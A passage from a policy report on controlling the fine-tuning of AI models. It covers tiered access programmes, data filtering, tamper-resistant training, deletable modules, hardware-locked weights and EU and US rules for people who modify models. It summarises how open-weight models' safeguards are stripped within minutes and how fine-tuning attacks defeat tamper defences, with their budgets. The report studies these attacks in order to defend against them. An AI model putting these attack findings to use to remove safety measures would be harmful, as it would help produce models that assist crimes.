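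Thinking Machines took a different approach with Tinker, a fine-tuning service it launched in October 2025. Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models on the company's computers, and customers can download the weights they have trained. The company can vet customers and refuse jobs, but it cannot monitor a model or take it back once the customer has downloaded the weights.

| Company | Models | Who can fine-tune them | Date of information |
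|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Recently active customers, until 6 January 2027 | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Approved customers | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b | Public preview | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Its own MAI models | Cloud customers | June 2026 |
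| Google | Gemini | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models | Customers, who can keep the weights | October 2025 |

### Vetted access for sensitive work

Some developers already vary access according to who the customer is and what the work involves. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems. Defenders have to find the same weaknesses as attackers, so a model that refuses all requests to look for them is of little use to defenders, but granting every request would also help attackers.

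OpenAI split the programme into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval, provides models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. Customers may use them to reproduce attacks and break into systems whose owners have authorised the test. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which can investigate and reproduce weaknesses.

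OpenAI's life sciences programme has similar conditions. It offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model with specialised biological knowledge, only to approved organisations, whose authorised users may use it only for internal research.

These programmes mostly govern the use of models. OpenAI does the specialised training itself, and even a Daybreak Red customer receives a finished model. But developers could apply the same idea to fine-tuning. Any paying customer might be allowed to train a small, older model, subject to automatic checks. A verified company could train a stronger one. Training the newest models, or using sensitive biological or security data, would require approval for a named project and a human review of the data and the result. Microsoft's restrictions on GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier rule on reinforcement fine-tuning were steps in this direction, though both companies based their conditions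 more on the model and method than on the purpose.

Fine-tuning would need stricter terms than use. When a security company sends Daybreak a suspicious request, OpenAI can refuse it and answer the next one, but a fine-tuned model keeps what it has learned and may serve thousands of people whom the developer never vetted. Approval should therefore cover one specific base model, dataset and group of users, and the customer should have to reapply if any of them changes. A supplier approved to build a tool for hospital staff could not then sell the same model to the public as a replacement for a doctor.

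Such a system would favour companies that can afford the paperwork. A university group or a two-person firm may have no compliance department and little business history, even if its project is safer than a large company's. The developer could reduce the problem by letting small applicants start with a limited number of users, then lifting the limit once the model has worked safely under monitoring.

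The tiers would also be company policy, so the company could change them as its business changed, which it could not do with access limits set by a government. They would bind only people who want that company's models. For example, an applicant whom OpenAI turns down can still download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without anyone's permission.

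## Limiting the fine-tuning of open-weight models

Someone who only wants a model that refuses nothing may not need training data. In May 2026 the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused to discuss. According to The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

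The newspaper ran its tests with Alice, an AI safety group. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

These tests show that the models would answer, but not that the answers would be correct or useful. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge. A developer's best chance to act is therefore before release, when it can still decide what the model knows and whether to publish it. After release, the developer depends mostly on other people's cooperation, unless it publishes the weights in encrypted form.

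### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model trained without text on a subject can provide little information about it, even after its refusals are removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

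The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, over ten times as many as the best earlier defences. They scored no worse than the unfiltered model on general tests.

The attack needed little computing power, taking about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The team concedes that a few thousand more steps would cost very little, and expects good training material to be the main bottleneck. It used 24,453 documents from an earlier research project whose total cost, including its test questions, was over $200,000. An amateur would struggle to assemble a similar collection, but a well-funded group with its own biologists probably would not.

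A user could paste a relevant paper into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. A second defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. They point out that someone who can search for the right document can also read it without a model's help.

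The results are more encouraging for people who modify models in good faith. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The hospital's supplier would probably not restore dangerous knowledge by accident, but it could still weaken the model's refusals. The filter might also have removed knowledge the hospital needs. The team tested harmless biology only at school and college level. They left out virology and medical genomics, both of which a hospital would want its assistant to know, because these subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous topics.

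Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, than general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to trick. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material may fail to recognise a malicious request. This is a serious concern for closed models, but it matters less for open-weight models because anyone can remove their refusals.

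OpenAI had less success with filtering in gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. It reused an existing filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After training both to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

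The two results conflict less than they seem to. If a developer halves the training data, a fact that appeared in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter instead dropped every document with two suspicious terms. O'Brien and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their training data or safeguards. OpenAI's comparison is a rougher test because it involved two separately developed models.

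Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from its training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtering roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the model still outperformed its predecessor.

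The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot filtered late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes the removed text as part of "mid-training", a stage after the model has already read most of its data. The new model also has the same base as its predecessor (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it kept what that base had learned. Finding a security hole also mostly requires a good understanding of code, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The company's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can meet that standard while still helping a mediocre hacker considerably.

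### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make the finished model hard to retrain. One approach is to simulate an attack during training. The developer fine-tunes the model towards harmful behaviour, sees how quickly the safeguards fail, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack works less well next time.

Developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best such defences withstand only several hundred training steps when outside teams attack them. Part of this gap arises because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. At 16 examples per step, as in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so a defence that withstands "thousands of examples" may have withstood only a few hundred steps.

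The rest of the gap probably comes from how each side tests. The makers usually train against a narrow class of attacks, while an outsider can vary the data, the learning rate and the method, and needs only one combination that works. Failed attempts are also cheap. Casper and colleagues think even attacks of several thousand steps might cost only tens of dollars.

Training of this kind also tends to hide an ability rather than remove it, so a little more training can bring it back. Methods that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. At present, tamper-resistant training can delay a casual user, but it won't stop someone who knows how to run an ordinary fine-tuning program. If it fails as easily as circuit breaking did after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, fine-tuning on the hospital supplier's consultations will undo it too.

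### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering gives everyone the same model, including vaccine researchers who need the material the developer left out. Training a separate model for each group would solve this but cost far too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a study by AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get several versions from one training run.

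Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. In the main test the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. With x as the numbers entering this part of a layer, the output is

core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cyber(x) + m₃ · nuclear(x) + m₄ · Lisp(x)

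where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to its predictions. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns from only about half, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. On ordinary text the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is also active for a fifth of the batches, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

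A developer that hosts a model can turn on sensitive modules for approved customers. Anyone who downloads the weights could turn them on too, so the developer has to delete those modules before an open release. It could keep the complete model for vetted laboratories.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights. Deleting a module removed a subject about as well as leaving it out of the training data, and a single training run produced all 16 combinations of the four modules. To measure removal, they compared each model with an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicted text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even a model that has never seen any virology scores well above zero, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English.

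GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when the team left half the training data unlabelled, which is closer to what developers face in practice. Filtering let unlabelled sensitive text through, and the average score on the supposedly removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The team thinks a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

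There is less evidence on tampering. The team's attack used only 512 passages for each subject, or about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The team expects a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Its largest model had 5 billion weights, and the team has not tested what happens when a developer later trains such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too mixed up with useful knowledge for any method to separate.

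*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes publishing a single set of weights that contains both public and restricted capabilities. Rearranging the weights would unlock the restricted ones, so the developer wouldn't have to distribute extra modules to approved users. But every downloaded copy would contain the restricted capabilities in some form, and the developer could never withdraw those copies if someone found a way to unlock them without approval. Deleting a module before release seems safer.

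### Attacking the model before release

A developer can find out how much damage fine-tuning might do by trying it first. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker would. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch.

Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, the researchers also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised questions, some from experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

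The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well on average in tests by an outside group, SecureBio. The hacking training made little difference, and neither version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then published the original weights but not the fine-tuned ones.

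These attacks differ enormously in size, so a developer's statement that its model "resists fine-tuning" means little without the attacker's budget.

| Attack | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times on Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes, ordinary hardware | The model answered questions it had refused |
| Outside teams on tamper-resistant models | Several hundred steps | Even the best defences failed |
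| Roland and colleagues on GRAM | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | Removal held up about as well as with filtered data |
| O'Brien and colleagues on filtered models | 305 million tokens, 17 hours on two GPUs | The models stayed largely ignorant of the removed subject |
| Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss | OpenAI's own training methods, with a budget of millions of dollars in mind | Biology scores rose but stayed below OpenAI's "High" level |

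This kind of test doesn't restrict users. It works only if the developer is prepared to cancel or change the release when the result is bad. The result can also become outdated, because the weights stay public while fine-tuning methods improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might have gained more by restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

Wallace and colleagues also judged gpt-oss partly by how much it added to the risk from existing open-weight models. This test is sensible for a single release, but each model in a long series could pass it by adding only a little risk while the total kept growing. They warn of this and recommend considering the absolute risk too.

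Open-weight models have since come much closer to the best closed ones. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's reassuring result from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with current models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

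### Staged release

A developer can first offer a model through a service, watch how people use it, and release the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The British institute found it well behind the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, and Moonshot released the weights.

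K3.1 Pro was available as a service for only twelve days before its weights were released. That is enough time to run standard tests, but probably not enough to learn how thousands of customers misuse a model. Outsiders with access only to the service also can't fine-tune the model, which is what they most need to try. The developer could give a few trusted testers the weights early, or open a temporary fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues suggest leaving the fine-tuning data on such a service largely unrestricted, since the developer wants to see what people would do with the real weights.

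A delay is useful only if the developer can still change the release date. If a developer has promised the weights by a certain day, a worrying result puts it in an awkward position with customers and competitors. Publishing the conditions for release along with the date would make the release easier to postpone.

In some intermediate stages, users never get the whole model. A developer might publish most of the layers and run the rest on its own servers, so that users can't generate any reply without the developer's cooperation. This makes the model slower, and researchers don't yet know how many layers a developer must withhold to prevent someone from reconstructing them.

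### Gated downloads, licences and removal

A gated download requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before they get the model's weights. It can keep out people who give up easily and can give the developer a record of who took a copy. It stops working as soon as someone who has downloaded the weights uploads them elsewhere.

The terms usually come as a licence. Participants at a 2024 workshop with GitHub discussed licences that ban harmful uses, and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends that developers consider making users accept the terms before access. It also warns that such licences may be hard to enforce. It distinguishes between reckless and malicious users, which helps explain whom a licence can influence. A hospital supplier with a registered office and a lawyer has reason to obey a clause that requires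 safety tests after fine-tuning, but an anonymous person who wants help with a crime does not, and the developer would have to find that person before it could sue.

People who later modify a model may also never learn of a restriction that the original developer put in the licence. Jewitt and colleagues found that most models with permissive licences lacked the licence text.

Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro explicitly allows fine-tuning and redistribution. According to Metro Libre, it sets two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to the model and takes in over $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The second condition gives users a little information about provenance, but only in very large products. A developer could attach a similar requirement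 to every derivative with almost no burden on honest modifiers.

Hubs can remove altered models, and the tests of descent described earlier could help them find copies under new names. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) says that Moonshot distributes its weights through Hugging Face. Hugging Face also hosts a large share of other developers' models, so removing a derivative there would make it much harder for casual users to find. But Casper and colleagues report that such platforms can struggle to identify models that break their rules. Even after a model is removed, people who already have a copy can keep it and share it directly.

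Removing the software that strips safeguards is harder to justify. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. The same reasoning might apply to software that strips safeguards. Researchers need it to measure how well safeguards hold up, and a ban would leave developers as the only people able to check their own claims.

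### Weights that unlock only on approved hardware

A company that wants customers to run its model on their own machines but not change it can distribute the weights in encrypted form. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside secure hardware, released a draft standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, said the standard "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

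The developer and the custodian of the decryption key sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to run them. When a customer starts the model, the customer's machine sends a request for permission to a key service, which replies with a single-use challenge. The machine's secure hardware then signs an attestation containing the challenge, a measurement of the running software (much like a hash) and a new public key.

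The service compares all this with the manifest and checks that the hardware's certificates are valid. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key so that only that machine can open it. The single-use challenge prevents a customer from replaying an old attestation, and the new public key makes the reply useless to anyone who intercepts it. If the customer changes the software, the measurement changes and the service withholds the key.

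Fine-tuning is then impossible unless the manifest lists a program that does it. A developer could approve a program that trains the model, runs a set of safety tests and signs a record of the result. The hospital would then have a certificate from software that its supplier couldn't secretly edit. Permission can also expire, so the approved software has to renew it regularly and, if renewal fails, stop the model and erase the key. This would let the developer recall a model much as it can withdraw a hosted one.

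The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate secure servers with AMD and Intel processors, but the public demonstration runs as an ordinary program on one computer, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder instead of a real key. Siddique reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the program released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. All 91 checks in the public test suite passed, but they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The demonstration is good evidence that the rules work as written, but it does not show that real hardware would keep the weights secret.

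Approved software can also be unsafe. If it includes a function for exporting the weights, the customer can export them and the attestation will still be valid. Someone who extracts a signing key from the secure hardware could forge attestations that the service cannot tell from real ones. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and the customer has the machine in its own building. If the weights leak even once, they become as uncontrollable as any others on the internet.

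Even if the hardware is secure, a hardware-locked model is in practice a closed model that runs on the customer's premises. Anyone might be able to download the encrypted file, but it is useless without the key. Users can't run the model independently, which is why Casper and colleagues do not count hardware-locked releases as open-weight. They also can't inspect the weights, fine-tune them without permission, or keep using them after the developer withdraws its approval, so most of the usual case for open weights no longer applies.

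That could suit the hospital well. Its patients' records would stay in the building, and its supplier could fine-tune the model only with approved software. But the supplier would have to choose this model over ordinary open-weight models, which it can already download and change as it likes.

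## Legal duties of those who modify a model

The hospital's supplier can fine-tune an ordinary open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it may be legally responsible for the result. Some laws require modifiers to take steps before any harm occurs, such as documenting what they changed. Liability law determines who pays after someone is harmed. The supplier could have no duties as a model's provider under the EU's AI Act and still owe an injured patient compensation.

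### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks). The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act recognises that people can fine-tune such a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when this makes them providers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the range of tasks the model can handle, its capabilities, or its systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original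 model's training compute as an indicator of a significant change.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. A modifier who can neither find nor estimate the figure uses a fallback value, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

The fallback values can be much stricter than the real threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and never published the number. The real threshold is 3 × 10^24, but a modifier who can't estimate the training compute has to use 3.3 × 10^22, which is 90 times lower. A provenance certificate that listed the training compute would let the modifier use the real threshold.

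In practice, few modifiers come anywhere near either number. At the usual six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 medical consultations of 500 tokens each, takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations.

If the original training took 10^25 operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, about 800,000 times the number of operations in this example. Even the lower fallback value is about 8,000 times that number.

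The number of weights is the same in both training runs, so the rule effectively compares amounts of text. The original model in this example would have been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to fine-tune it on about 8 trillion more to become a provider.

The rule applies only to those who are neither the original developer nor acting on the developer's behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified it. The developer may therefore remain responsible for the fine-tuned model even though the customer chose the data.

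### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider must document its changes for regulators and for companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification, so the modifier doesn't have to reconstruct how another company trained the original. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

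Someone who releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, is exempt from the documentation duties and doesn't need a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and a data summary.

The duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties apply even if the provider releases the weights openly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a recall.

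The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists postponed deadlines and a new ban on apps that create fake nude images, but no change to the one-third rule. The Commission can revise or withdraw its guidelines at any time without new legislation.

The Act also has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a change can move a system into a stricter category, for example when someone uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The system rules matter more to the hospital's supplier than the rule for models. If its assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, the supplier will have to meet the requirements for the whole system, however little compute it used to modify the model. But according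 to Mayer Brown, the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### Harmful changes need little compute

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. Suppose the supplier fine-tunes a model of 8 billion weights, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, on 8,000 consultations. The fine-tuning uses less than a millionth of the threshold compute. Yet Seth and colleagues found that 8,000 consultations were enough to weaken a model's refusals, and Betley and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with even fewer examples.

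Small modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a model that has already been trained. Most of the techniques improved test scores more than using five times as much training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Someone who strips the safeguards from a very powerful model in ten minutes seems to meet the guidelines' written test for becoming a provider, since the change could greatly increase systemic risk, but doesn't reach the indicator of a third of the original compute. In principle, the guidelines allow for such cases, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the European Commission promises to look at each case individually. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances",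 specifically when they exceed a third of the original compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission has sensible reasons for a simple rule. Thousands of companies, many of them small, need to know whether they have legal duties, and compute is fairly easy to estimate. A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because training on the same text takes more compute in a larger model. The Commission also reasons that a modification this large will involve enough new data to justify a copyright policy and will change systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee.

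These are good reasons to spare a small firm from paperwork, but weaker reasons to let it skip safety tests. Even the original developer often can't foresee the effect of a small modification, because the same kind of training data can leave one model's refusals almost intact and ruin another's.

An alternative to a compute threshold is to measure the change in behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues suggest comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. A regulator could also look for simpler measures that predict the change, such as the amount of fine-tuning data. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to policymakers. They also report no known technique for limiting in advance how far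 a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. If that is right, no compute threshold can guarantee that the modifications below it are harmless.

Sending a few hundred harmful requests to both models would have revealed the drop in refusals, at a much lower cost to a small firm than a full comparison of abilities.

### Hacker and Holweg's two-part test

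Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third threshold but add a check of the likely consequences. A modifier would become a provider if it either exceeds the threshold or finds that its change creates a major risk. The check simplifies an engineering method in which a company lists the ways a product could fail and considers how severe, likely and hard to detect each failure would be.

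In their examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually create no new duties, while fine-tuning on hate speech would create them, however little compute it took. Changing the weights to disable refusals would also make someone a provider. Connecting a model to a company's ordinary archive would not, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear regulator might, even though the weights stay the same.

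Hacker and Holweg's check would catch people who deliberately strip safeguards, at least if they obey the law. It is less reliable for the hospital's supplier. Someone who looks at medical consultations and asks what could go wrong may think of bad dosage advice, but probably not of a model that becomes more willing to help with crimes. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that even minimal fine-tuning can cause unexpected misalignment, but they rejected requiring full tests after every modification as too burdensome for small companies. It would be reasonable to add a short standard test of refusals to their check.

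The Commission's draft of April 2025 contained a second trigger that the final rule for modifiers lacks. Under the draft, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work pushed a model's total compute past 10^25 operations for the first time. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, but the second company isn't a provider under the final indicator because it added only 22% of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg supported the extra trigger because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the strictest duties by dividing the training between them, and for that reason dropping it looks like a mistake.

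Under another proposal, developers and modifiers would share the work of compliance. The original developer would run standard tests on its model and publish the results. The modifier would repeat those tests on the modified model, compare the results, and add tests suited to its intended use. Small firms could work from templates.

This requires access to the original model, so Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit unmodified copies. A second voluntary register would describe modified models. To encourage deposits, a new law could presume that the original developer was at fault if it had not deposited a copy. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing its evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement.

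They would also create duties lighter than those of a full provider. A company would have to assess the risks of a substantial change before release, in proportion to the change. For a minor change, it would only have to consider the consequences and keep a record.

One legal argument, based on an analogy with a rule for high-risk systems, is that a company that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model should count as its provider. This would have odd results. The company could acquire more duties by naming the model after itself than by badly weakening the model's refusals, and it could avoid those duties by choosing an invented name like "UnicornGPT".

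### Duties for modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with risky modifications. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to guard against what modifiers might do, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Direct regulation lets an official step in when a modifier makes a model dangerous. But it brings many small firms under supervision, and some modifiers would ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check.

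Rules for original developers cover far fewer companies than rules for those who modify models, and most of these companies have the money and staff to comply. Such rules could require a developer to test how its model behaves after fine-tuning, or to vet the customers of its fine-tuning service. Developers might respond by banning modifications or by watching their customers too closely. Many of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models. If the rules bind only the original developer, it could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do.

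Voluntary guidance needs no new law and lets governments try out requirements before making them compulsory, but it does nothing about people who ignore it. Liability law can deal with dangers that nobody predicted, but only after harm has occurred, and a victim may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including the risks of modification in any rules for original developers. They would regulate modifiers only if harm continued despite these measures. They found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. The small number of cases is a fair reason to start with a narrow rule, but a government that waits for proof needs a way to collect it, such as records of what people changed.

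A narrow rule might apply only to modifications of models that the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to think that the risk might now be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the model was still safe enough or that it had dealt with the danger.

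The word "knowingly" matters because a supplier that never tests its assistant won't know that the refusals have weakened, while a competitor that runs the tests will. The rule would then burden the more careful company. A short compulsory test would remove this incentive not to test.

Williams and colleagues also draw a comparison with aviation. To make a major change to a certified aircraft, a company other than the manufacturer generally needs a supplemental type certificate. The company has to show that the changed aircraft still meets the safety requirements, and it takes responsibility for the change. Minor changes go through a simpler process. The authorities decide which changes are major by their possible effect on safety, so changing a small part can require as much scrutiny as changing a large one.

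That is a good argument against relying on compute alone. The comparison with aircraft is weaker on prediction and enforcement. Engineers can usually calculate how a new part will affect an aircraft, but nobody can yet calculate how new training data will affect a model. An airline also can't legally fly an uncertified aircraft, while anyone can run a modified model on their own computer.

### Regulating companies instead of models

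Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, not to each model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A law could identify these companies by their annual spending on AI research and development, for example.

They consider training compute an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, because much of developers' progress now comes from later training and from giving models more time to reason. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves, such as how it protects its secrets or uses unreleased models internally, and a rule for individual models can miss this. A spending threshold would also exempt small companies, even if cheaper hardware let them train models that once cost a fortune.

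Under such a law, a large developer that fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model would have duties however little compute it used, while a three-person firm that did the same thing would have none. This suits Ball and Ramakrishnan's purpose of governing the companies at the frontier, but it doesn't cover dangerous modifications by small firms. A government worried about those would need another rule.

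### How American laws count fine-tuning

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold.

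A law that sets a threshold for a model's total training compute must specify whose compute counts. Otherwise, a student who spent ten minutes fine-tuning a very large open-weight model would take on all the duties of its developer, because the model would be above the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, which on the most natural reading excludes the student.

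The duties in SB 53 also depend on the size of the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would count later fine-tuning towards a compute threshold. This would prevent a developer from staying below the threshold by calling part of its training "fine-tuning", but it would do little about small, harmful changes by outsiders.

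An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modifiers more directly. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold was close to a third of the bill's main threshold of 10^26, a fraction similar to the EU's. Below that level, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This would have made someone responsible for small modifications, but the developer of an open-weight model has little control over them after release.

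| Rule | When a modifier takes on duties | Would it cover the hospital's supplier? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Significant change, usually over a third of the original compute | Almost certainly not | In use, not binding |
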